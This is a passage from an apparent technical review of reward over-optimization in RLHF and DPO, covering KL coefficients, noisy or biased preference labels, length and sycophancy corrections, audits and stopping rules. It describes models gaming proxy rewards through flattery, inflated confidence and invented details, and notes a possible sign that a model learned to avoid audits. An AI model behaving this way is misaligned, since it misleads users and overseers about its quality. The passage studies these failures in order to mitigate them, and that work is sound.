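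Training with the reasoning judges also ended an average of 130 points below its peak, compared with 60 for the others. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, so this does not prove that reasoning makes a judge worse.

One likely cause is that the team measured the judge's accuracy on stories written by people, while training relied on its verdicts on the model's own stories, which kept changing. Errors also matter more when they recur across many pairs, because they can then teach the model a habit.

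Ivison and colleagues found a similar mismatch among four reward models. The one that scored highest (79.8) on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, produced the language model with the lowest average score, 61.6. The one that scored lowest on RewardBench (61.0) produced a language model that averaged 62.2.

### When the reference model is the problem

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, found a case where a smaller KL coefficient works better when there is more noise. They added poor answers to the fine-tuning examples but left the preference data unchanged. On a dataset of film reviews, a coefficient of 0.01 worked better than 0.1 when all the fine-tuning examples were poor. On HH-RLHF, the best coefficient fell as the share of poor examples rose.

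They explain this with a formula for the coefficient that corresponds to a given KL budget:

β = √(V / (2 × KL budget))

V is the variance of the reward among the reference model's answers. If V is 1, a budget of 2 nats corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5, and a budget of 8 nats to 0.25. The formula does not account for noise. Wu and colleagues argue separately that a worse reference model needs a larger budget, because better answers are further from it.

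This agrees with the results of Ye and colleagues for oracle labels, where the examples were also poor but the labels were good, and smaller coefficients worked better. Poor examples and poor labels have opposite effects because poor examples make the starting point worse, which leaves less reason to stay near it, while poor labels make the reward worse, which leaves less reason to follow it.

A simple example shows both effects. Suppose each prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, with a reward gap of 1 between them. Reliable feedback favours the correct answer on 95% of prompts, and unreliable feedback on 80%. The table gives the average accuracy of the exact solution, with the best result in each column in bold.

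| KL coefficient β | Good reference model, reliable feedback | Good reference model, unreliable feedback | Poor reference model, unreliable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 95.1% | **92.2%** | 45.8% |
| 0.5 | **96.3%** | 89.8% | 61.9% |
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| 0.1 | 95.0% | 80.0% | **80.0%** |

With a good reference model, the best coefficient in the table rises from 0.5 to 1 when the feedback is less reliable. With a poor reference model and the same less reliable feedback, the best coefficient is 0.1. Strong training moves the model's accuracy toward the reliability of the feedback, so it helps only if the model started below that level.

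The last column of the example overstates the benefit of strong training. Strong training failed when Ye and colleagues used it with a poor reference model and unreliable feedback. Real problems have many possible wrong answers and, as described earlier, DPO can raise the probability of answers that no judge has compared. Training on feedback that is right about most pairs can therefore still make a model worse.

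Wu and colleagues also tested random errors in the preference labels. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 54.4% to 49.0%. In a similar test on film reviews, lowering the KL coefficient did not restore performance. The model also drifted less during training when more labels were wrong, which fits the earlier point that random flips shrink the reward gap. With 40% of labels flipped, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.19. Dividing the coefficient by about five would restore that gap's original effect but also magnify chance errors in a limited dataset.

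### From unreliable labels to a known bias

A team therefore cannot work out which way to move the coefficient just from knowing that its labels are unreliable. In the earlier model with one bias and quadratic harm, the best coefficient was 0.25 for a bias of 0.5. A larger bias would raise it. If a tenth of the labels also flip at random, and there is enough data to average out chance errors, the best coefficient instead falls to about 0.2 because all reward gaps shrink.

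None of these sweeps varies a bias of known direction and size together with training strength. Ye and colleagues used small judges that probably made systematic errors, but did not measure which features those judges favoured. Hiss and colleagues measured how far their judge disagreed with a stronger one, but did not identify the cause. The sweeps also do not vary the learning rate together with feedback quality.

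Researchers could test this directly with a gold reward model that penalises excessive length. They would add a fixed bonus for longer answers when the reward model labels the training pairs, then leave it out when the reward model scores the results. Repeating this with several bonuses, KL coefficients and learning rates would show how the best setting depends on the bias. If the simple model is right, doubling the bonus should make the best KL coefficient four times as large.

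## Does correcting the bias make stronger training safe?

Correcting a known bias can improve a model, but it does not by itself make stronger training safe. Any part of the bias that the correction misses still grows as training gets stronger, and so do other biases. The correction can also introduce new faults, which tests on a fixed set of answers cannot detect.

### Adjusting the loss for random flips

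The simplest correction assumes that every label has the same chance, ε, of pointing the wrong way. Let m be the reward gap between the answer the rater preferred and the other one, and let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the usual loss. A team that knows ε can minimise

[(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(−m) is the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. The formula gives the loss on correct labels when averaged over random flips, because the reversed terms cancel.

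In an earlier example, flipping a tenth of the labels shrank a reward gap of 1 to 0.78. The adjusted loss restores the gap to 1, which is equivalent to raising the tilt by 29%, so this correction makes training stronger. It also magnifies chance errors by about 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Errors grow by a factor of 1.25 when a tenth of the labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are. At 40%, a team needs roughly 25 times as many labels to get the same precision as with no flipped labels.

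With enough data, ordinary losses already cope well with randomly flipped preference labels. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. They prove that if the model's internal representations clearly separate prompts that need different answers, errors stay close to zero up to a flip rate just below 50%. The gap between that rate and 50% shrinks like √(log N / N), where N is the number of preference pairs, so it is about eight times smaller with 100,000 pairs than with 1,000. But the guarantee covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

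An adjustment for random flips can make a rater bias worse, because it treats the bias as a real preference that noise has weakened. Suppose two answers are equally good, and a length bonus of 0.5 makes raters choose the longer one 62% of the time. If the team assumes a flip rate of 10%, the adjusted loss turns 62% into 65% and raises the bonus to 0.63.

A flip rate that depends on length would work better. Suppose raters who would otherwise choose the shorter answer switch to the longer one with probability ρ. The true share preferring the longer answer is then (observed share − ρ)/(1 − ρ), and ρ = 0.245 corrects the observed 62% to 50%. However, to measure ρ, the team needs pairs for which it already knows the better answer.

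### Penalising a named feature

Another kind of correction subtracts a penalty from the reward:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × φ(y)

Here φ(y) measures a feature of the answer, such as its length, and λ is the size of the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses a common way to set λ, which is to regress the reward model's scores on a list of features and use the coefficient of the unwanted one. Repeating the regression on the corrected scores gives a coefficient of zero for that feature and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

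In DPO, the penalty goes into the loss. The exact solution for the corrected reward implies that the raters' reward is r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ × length(y), plus a constant. The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes

−log σ( β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) + λ × (length of winner − length of loser) )

Suppose λ is 0.002 per token and the winner is 200 tokens longer, so the last term is 0.4. A 73% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the model has to learn only the remaining 0.6. At β = 0.1, the log of the winner-to-loser probability ratio then has to rise by 6 nats, compared with 10 without the correction. If the winner is 200 tokens shorter, the log ratio has to rise by 14 nats.

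For agreement, φ can be the output of a linear probe. Researchers train the probe to predict whether an answer agrees with the user, using a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting such a probe's output from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

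A team can also reduce the influence of labels it distrusts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own weight, w:

P(A beats B) = σ(w × (r(A) − r(B))), where w = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight w falls to one half when D reaches the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. The paper calls this weight β, but it is not a KL coefficient. If θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so a comparison keeps nearly full weight when the rater avoids a common mistake.

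The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions that tempt people into errors such as the gambler's fallacy. They paired each correct answer with a typical biased one, and simulated raters often preferred the biased answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these labels, then trained a language model with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on the larger of two datasets, where the model scored 42.4% before training.

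| Labels favouring the biased answer | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Lowering every weight by the same amount did not help. This is expected, because a constant weight only rescales the reward, and GRPO cancels the scale.

When three quarters of the labels favour the wrong answer, the reward model learns the right answer only if correct labels carry more than three times the weight of biased labels. Much of the information about which answer is right therefore comes from the judge rather than the raters. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 bias types on which the judge was right over 85% of the time. It rose by at most one percentage point for the four types on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

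Horter and colleagues show that correction can make training succeed despite badly biased labels, at least when questions have a single right answer. The corrected and uncorrected runs used identical training settings, so the experiment does not test whether correction makes stronger training safe. A bias toward longer answers would also be harder to correct, because a judge can see that a rater chose the longer answer but not why.

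Huang and colleagues base their weights on disagreement among raters. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by ½ × (1 + tanh(s)), where s is 1 minus the entropy, in bits, of the reliability-weighted vote. In the earlier example, two raters with a reliability of 0.6 chose A and one with 0.8 chose B. The weighted vote is 60 to 40, which gives the pair a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair.

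On the MultiPref dataset, the full method raised a Llama 3 model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 35.6% to 38.3%. Using the method's re-estimated labels without the weights gave 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the labels. Like the reliability estimates, the weights don't correct for a bias that all raters share, because a unanimous vote for the longer answer gets the maximum weight.

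### The smallest penalty that stops agreement rising

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty designed to change the trained model as little as possible. They consider every model that agrees with a user's false belief no more often than the reference model does, and look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary trained model. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one such model. A team would get it by subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

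λ = max(0, (1/t) × log(m₁/m₀))

As before, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(t × r) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. The penalty divides the odds by exp(t × λ), and the formula sets λ so that this equals m₁/m₀, which leaves the odds unchanged. The penalty doesn't affect the relative probabilities of answers within each group, so the model still learns which corrections are best. If training would already reduce agreement, λ is zero.

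With a reward gap of 0.5 and no variation within each group, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5 × t), so λ is 0.5 at every tilt. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, so does the corrected model, even at a tilt of 10, where agreement would reach 98% without the correction.

When rewards vary within each group, the penalty can depend on how strongly the team trains. If they follow normal distributions with variances v₁ for agreeing answers and v₀ for correcting ones, then

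λ = 0.5 + t × (v₁ − v₀)/2

When the variances are equal, the required penalty is still 0.5. If v₁ is larger by 0.2, the penalty must be 0.6 at a tilt of 1 and 1.5 at a tilt of 10.

The change is larger in the earlier example of rare high-scoring flattery, where answers that correct the user score 0.5, and answers that agree score 3 in 2% of cases and 0 otherwise.

| Tilt t | Penalty if every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more | Penalty with rare high-scoring flattery |
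|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.11 |

If a team sets the penalty at 0.60 for a tilt of 2 and then trains at a tilt of 4, agreement rises from 30% to 94%. A team that trains harder therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still change a lot on particular prompts. In an earlier example, the reward gap was +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. At a tilt of 10, a single penalty of 0.24 holds average agreement at 30%, but the model agrees 86% of the time on the prompts where agreeing earns the higher reward.

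The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement and knowledge of which prompts contain false beliefs. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer builds on a mistaken premise. Suppose the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers and the reward gap is again 0.5.

| Tilt t | Agreement with no penalty | Perfect detector | Detector that misses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 31% |
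| 2 | 54% | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 41% |
| 10 | 98% | 30% | 87% |

The imperfect detector works almost as well as a perfect one at a tilt of 1 but barely helps at a tilt of 10, because training has by then multiplied the undetected agreement by 148 relative to corrections. A bias correction that works in a weak run may therefore fail in a strong one. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against a noisy detector risks exploiting its errors, and they have not tested their bias correction in a training run.

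### Length correction did not remove the peak

In the simple model above, subtracting an estimated bias from the reward allowed much stronger training. Rafailov and colleagues tested something close to this with length-regularised DPO, a method some of them had developed. They compared training the 2.8-billion-parameter model from their summarisation experiment with and without the length term.

Adding the length term raised length-adjusted win rates, but the model still over-optimized. Over part of the range, its win rate was lower than with ordinary DPO. The researchers say the correction might make over-optimization worse. They conclude that training can exploit features other than length. If GPT-4, which judged the summaries, favours longer ones, the unadjusted win rates understate the benefit of the correction.

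The simple model suggests why real value would still peak as training gets stronger, even after correction. Suppose raters favour two independent features, each with a bias of 0.5 and the same quadratic harm as before (h = 1). The best tilt is 2. Removing one bias raises the best tilt to 4 and doubles the best gain in real value. But a team that assumed it had removed all the bias and trained at a tilt of 8 would lose the whole gain. In this model, correction allows somewhat stronger training, but the remaining bias still limits how strong it can be.

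This calculation covers only biases in the labels. DPO can also raise the probability of answers that no rater has compared, and a length term does not prevent that.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

Correcting one feature can also change others. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls this "reward bias substitution" when the model's true performance fails to improve. To test for it, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times, for 600 steps each, at β = 0.02.

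| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

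The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models then score the answer as more confident. A shorter answer may also give the model less room to work out the facts, which could explain some of the lost accuracy without any change in what is rewarded. Either way, a team that checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

The experiment is a harsh test of correction because the researchers chose λ in advance instead of estimating it from the reward model's actual length bias. A penalty that is too large can also make the rest of the reward count for too little. Suppose the answers in a GRPO group have a standard deviation of 50 tokens in length and 4 points in reward-model score. At λ = 8, the penalty also has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the penalty and the score are independent, dividing the total reward by its standard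 deviation cuts the score's weight by 29%.

The experiment also used a single KL coefficient and a fixed number of steps. It shows that a length penalty can do damage at one training strength, but not how the damage grows as training gets stronger.

Sycophancy may also be linked to length. The same team examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

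### Why a fixed test set cannot identify the problem

Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of length, stated confidence and quality, and only quality matters to users. A correction removes length from the score. The exact solution moves each feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward, so removing length changes the other two by

change in confidence = −t × (correlation of length with confidence)

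change in quality = −t × (correlation of length with quality)

Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlations between features are those in the reference model's answers. Removing the reward for length raises confidence if that model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, and lowers quality if its longer answers tend to be better.

*Reward Bias Substitution* uses this kind of example to prove that you cannot distinguish these outcomes with a fixed test set (Theorem 3.9). The table adapts the proof, with a tilt of 1. The four rows have the same reward model, correction and test set, and differ only in the reference model.

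| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score a team could calculate on the test set is the same in all four cases, because the answers and their rewards are the same. This is true even if the team knows the true quality of every test answer. To tell the cases apart, the team would need to know how the features occur together in the answers that the language model itself writes.

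The proof needs test answers that differ from the reference model's own. A team that knows β can still estimate the results of training in advance by sampling answers from the reference model and weighting each by exp(t × r), where t is the tilt and r is the answer's reward. This works best for weak training. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, then at a tilt of 1, 10,000 weighted answers give about as much information as 3,700 ordinary ones. At a tilt of 2 they are equivalent to about 180, and at a tilt of 3 to about one.

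The choice of test answers can also affect the correction. In another of the paper's examples, the reward contains length plus the square of length. The estimated length coefficient is 1.0 on answers of typical length, but −1.4 on answers that average 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Subtracting a length term with a negative coefficient would reward length instead of penalizing it.

The researchers found related problems when they re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was larger in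 size than before the correction.

The distinction matters because training and best-of-N only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model might score essays higher than one-line factual answers without favouring longer answers within either group. Removing that correlation across prompts would fix nothing and could create a bias towards short answers. After the correction, best-of-N did worse on AlpacaEval's length-corrected measure for two reward models and better for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one of them.

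### What measuring the trained model adds

A team can distinguish these outcomes by training one model with the correction and one without, then measuring the change in true quality and in each other feature it considers undesirable. These measurements are sufficient (Theorem 3.10). The proof is short because the paper defines the outcomes by exactly these changes.

The comparison can use short training runs or best-of-N sampling. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two reference models of different origins. The same measurements work for DPO.

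These measurements can rule out substitution only among the features the team listed. The quality measure also matters. In the GRPO experiment, checking responses against TriviaQA's known answers revealed a loss of quality that a judge biased toward confident answers might have missed.

Few published studies report enough to check whether correcting one bias replaces it with another. The researchers reviewed 30 papers on correcting reward biases, and none measured a stated list of other undesirable features in the trained model. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the papers, though for two of these the evidence comes from the researchers' own re-tests. Another twelve papers reported better quality in the trained model, which is evidence for correction but does not rule out a new bias.

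### Correction also changes training strength

Removing a feature from the reward usually changes the spread of the rewards, and therefore how strong training is at a given KL coefficient β. Let α be the spread of the original rewards divided by the spread of the corrected ones. Training on the corrected reward at β is then equivalent to rescaling that reward to match the original's spread and training at α × β.

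In the padding example, the reward was x + 0.5z. Removing z lowers the variance from 1.25 to 1, so α is 1.12. At a tilt of 4, this reduces the KL divergence from 10 to 8 nats, so some of the apparent benefit of a correction can come from weaker training.

The opposite can happen when features are negatively correlated. For example, in a reward of 0.5 × length + confidence + quality, length might have a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing length then raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2, because length partly cancelled the other two features. At the same KL coefficient, this makes the divergence 60% larger.

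GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so removing a bias leaves the overall scale unchanged but increases the weight of the remaining features. Suppose the reward is the sum of quality, a length bias and a confidence bias, which are independent and have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. Removing the length bias lowers the reward's standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.12, so quality and the confidence bias each count for 34% more. Correcting one bias therefore strengthens training on another, even when the two are uncorrelated.

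Ranking tests cannot detect a change in scale, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends reporting the size of the rewards before and after correction. To compare the corrected and uncorrected models fairly, a team could also adjust β so that both have the same KL divergence from the reference model.

### The case for correcting anyway

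Theorem 3.9 proves that a fixed test set can miss a harmful correction, not that corrections are usually harmful. In the examples above, a correction causes problems when the removed feature is correlated with quality or with another bias. A team can measure some of those correlations in its own model's answers before training. In the re-tests, the second published method, which removes a length signal with a linear probe, still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

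Leaving the bias in place has drawbacks too, since weaker training only slows its growth. When Horter and colleagues trained on mostly biased labels without correcting them, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 1.8%.

A team can correct several features together, which prevents the model from shifting between them as long as the measurements stay accurate during training, but this does not protect against features that nobody listed. In the GRPO experiment, a penalty on confidence might have prevented the rise in confidence but would not necessarily have restored accuracy.

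Smaller corrections may also avoid some of the damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests trying a range of partial penalties to find out why a correction lowered quality. If a smaller penalty improves quality, the original was too large. If every penalty lowers quality, the penalized feature probably carries useful information or tends to occur in better answers, and the team should not simply remove it.

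## How can a team find the stopping point during a real run?

A team can save checkpoints of the model at regular intervals and test each one on something other than the proxy reward, because the proxy reward usually keeps rising. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model can adopt a flattering tone with very little increase in KL divergence.

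### Stopping when test scores fall

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. The system tests each model at regular intervals. If the score falls twice in a row, the system ends the run and keeps the best-scoring checkpoint.

The researchers tested the rule only on simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. It kept rising in the other 40%, which were the healthy runs.

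| Stopping rule | Stopped runs that were declining | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The rule needs frequent and fairly precise tests. Testing after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%. With much noisier scores, the rule caught only 70% of the declining runs and stopped 14% of the healthy ones.

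The simulation also leaves out runs in which quality levels off. If the true score is flat and the errors are independent, three scores in a row will be in falling order one time in six. Over seven checks, the rule has a 60% chance of stopping such a run because of random error alone. More seriously, the 98% figure assumes a test without bias, because the simulated test score measures true quality by construction.

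### Stopping when answers become unusual

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers instead of falling scores. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers, keeping what helps to predict the raters' choices and discarding the rest. The detector then works in four steps:

1. Compress a sample of the reference model's answers, and record their average and spread.
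2. Compress the trained model's answers, and measure how far each one is from that average, allowing for the spread.
3. Flag an answer if less than 1% of the reference model's answers should be that far away.
4. Track the share of flagged answers during training.

With an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, stopping on this signal gave a higher win rate than using a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers had tuned the KL coefficient by hand, and they think the penalty did worse because it limited how much the model could improve. They give no threshold for stopping, so another team would have to choose its own.

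The detector may miss a rater bias. A bias helps predict the raters' choices, so the compression tends to keep it as if it were a real sign of quality. Miao and colleagues also tested the detector only against repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, not against sycophancy.

A steady shift in one feature is also hard to detect when many features are measured together. If training moves every answer by two standard deviations along one of 128 independent dimensions, the average squared distance rises only from 128 to 132, and the share of flagged answers rises from 1% to about 2%. The published detector transforms the numbers before measuring distance, so its sensitivity may differ from this example. A team that already suspects a particular feature should measure it directly.

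### Adding a trusted judge to the reward

Instead of stopping the run, a team can correct the reward as training goes on. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did this with random audits, in which a trusted but more expensive judge scores some of the answers. Their judge was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, which served as the gold reward. An answer that escapes the audit earns its proxy reward. An audited answer earns

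gold reward − F × max(0, proxy reward − gold reward − tolerance)

F sets the size of the penalty. The researchers set the tolerance so that only a tenth of the reference model's answers would exceed it. Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. The gap between the two rewards exceeds the tolerance by 0.5, so the answer's final reward is −2 if F is 5 and −24.5 if F is 50.

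The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 600 steps at β = 0.005. In the runs with fines, they kept F times the audited share at 1. Two Gemma 4 models that were not used in training compared the results with those of the reference model.

| Answers audited | Fine F | Win rate over the reference model | Gain in proxy reward without a matching gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
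| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| All | 0 | 75.7% | None |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. The researchers attribute this partly to how a few heavily penalized answers dominate the updates when audits are rare. Auditing 5% of answers without a penalty gave a win rate of only 68.0%, so the penalties seem to account for much of the improvement.

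Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5% of them requires about 15,000 judgements. A second reward model can easily make that many, but people judging one answer a minute would need about 256 hours.

The team also tried auditing only answers on which two proxy reward models disagreed by more than a set threshold. This raised the win rate to 73.1%, but the share of answers audited grew from the planned 5% to 8.2%, and the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which could mean the model was learning to avoid audits, though the difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

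The 2026 survey warns that any signal used in training comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward. A team that adds a judge to the reward should therefore use a different judge to decide when to stop.

### When the win rate rises but the answers get worse

In the unaudited runs, the win rate would have encouraged most teams to continue training, but a team that also tracked factual accuracy and invented details would have had reason to stop. The trained model's answers beat the reference model's 66.6% of the time. However, its share of correct answers to factual questions had fallen from 41% to 35%. When asked about laws, novels and towns that do not exist, it invented details 97% of the time, up from 83%.

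Wang and colleagues ran these tests only on the reference model and the final models, so the results do not show when the decline began. The win rate also came from ordinary prompts, which rarely test for invented facts. One of the Gemma models judged both the win rate and the inventions, but for the inventions the researchers told it that the item did not exist. A judge comparing two answers would not normally know this.

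A team also has to track the right fault. When the researchers trained a Llama model against a Llama-based reward model, invented details fell from 95% to 30%, but correct answers also fell, from 35% to 2%, because the model had almost stopped answering factual questions. Agreement with users' wrong suggestions barely changed in any of the runs. Neither reward model scored such agreement much higher, which fits the earlier result that a behaviour grows only if it earns a higher reward.

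The judge that decides when to stop must not share the raters' bias, or it will reward the feature that training is exaggerating. We can calculate the size of this effect in the earlier model with one bias (b = 0.5, h = 1) by assuming that the judge sees the harm from the feature but also adds its own bias times the feature to its score.

| Judge's bias | Tilt at which the judge's score peaks | Gain in real value there |
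|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.88 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |

A team will stop training too late if its judge shares the raters' bias, and too early if the judge has the opposite bias. A judge's preference for an unrelated feature that the raters ignore would not shift the stopping point, because training would not change that feature.

### A run with five checkpoints

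Suppose a team trains a model for 1,000 steps and tests it every 200 steps. The team measures the model's accuracy on 2,000 questions with known answers and how often it agrees with the false beliefs in 1,000 prompts. The team also uses an AI judge to compare the model's answers with the reference model's, and this judge is as biased toward long and agreeable answers as the raters are.

Before the run, the team decides to pause if either of these happens:

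- Agreement with false beliefs is more than 5 percentage points above the reference model's.
- Answers are more than 25% longer than the reference model's, and accuracy has not clearly improved since the last checkpoint.

The team will then repeat the test on new prompts. If the result holds, the team will end the run and keep the most accurate checkpoint within the limits. The numbers below are invented.

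| Step | Proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Preference win rate | Checked accuracy | Length (tokens) | Agreement with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 60.0% | 210 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.60 | 2 | 57% | 63.0% | 225 | 21% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 5 | 62% | 65.5% | 250 | 22% |
| 600 | 1.30 | 9 | 66% | 66.0% | 290 | 27% |
| 800 | 1.50 | 14 | 69% | 65.0% | 345 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 20 | 71% | 62.5% | 420 | 43% |

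At step 400, agreement is up by 2 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so the increase could be chance. At step 600, agreement is up by 7 points, more than three standard errors. Answers are also 38% longer than at the start, while accuracy has risen by only 0.5 points since step 400, well within its margin of error. The team pauses the run and tests the model on 1,000 new prompts, where the agreement rate is 26%. The team then ends the run and keeps the model from step 400.

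The last two rows show what would have happened if the team had continued. The proxy reward and the win rate keep rising to the end, so neither can show the team when to stop. Stopping after two falls in accuracy would end the run at step 1,000 and select the checkpoint from step 600, which agrees with false beliefs 27% of the time. A KL budget of 10 nats would also allow that checkpoint.

Repeating the test matters because checking two limits at five checkpoints gives ten chances of a false alarm. If each check has an independent 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The team also needs a separate set of questions for the final accuracy figure, because the best score among several checkpoints tends to overstate that checkpoint's accuracy.

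The team could also have predicted the problem at step 400. If agreeing answers scored 0.4 higher at that point, then by the earlier growth formula their share would rise at a rate of 0.22 × 0.78 × 0.4, or about 7 percentage points per further unit of tilt. The earlier error-bound rule could also give a stopping point, but only if the team knew the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

### Different KL coefficients for different examples

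A team can also vary the strength of training between preference pairs. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, had three AI models rate how large the difference in quality was in each of about 60,000 pairs, and how confident they were that the label was right. Both ratings run from 0 to 1. Each pair's KL coefficient in DPO is then

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size of the difference × confidence

The method sets these values before training and does not change them. The researchers told the AI models not to count length as a sign of quality and to give low confidence to doubtful labels.

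The paper describes a larger β as stronger training, although it usually means weaker training. Each description is right at a different point in a run. At the start, a pair with β = 0.3 changes the model ten times as fast as one with β = 0.03, but its effect fades sooner. To express a 90% preference, the winner-to-loser log ratio has to rise by 7 nats at β = 0.3 and by 73 nats at β = 0.03. Once both ratios have risen by about 10 nats, the doubtful pair (β = 0.03) has the stronger effect. The method therefore favours trusted labels in a short run, but a very long run could reverse this.

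The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, in percent, after training on these pairs.

| Model | Best single β | Default coefficients for each pair | Best of several versions | Random coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 | 6.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 | 39.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.57 | – | 31.23 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 | 32.02 |

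The default version beat random coefficients but not a well-chosen single β. The best versions did better on two of the four models, but He and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same benchmark. The method mainly saves a team from searching for a good β for each model. It is unlikely to remove a bias that the AI models share with the raters, because those models would rate the biased labels as reliable.

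### Collecting new preferences as the model moves

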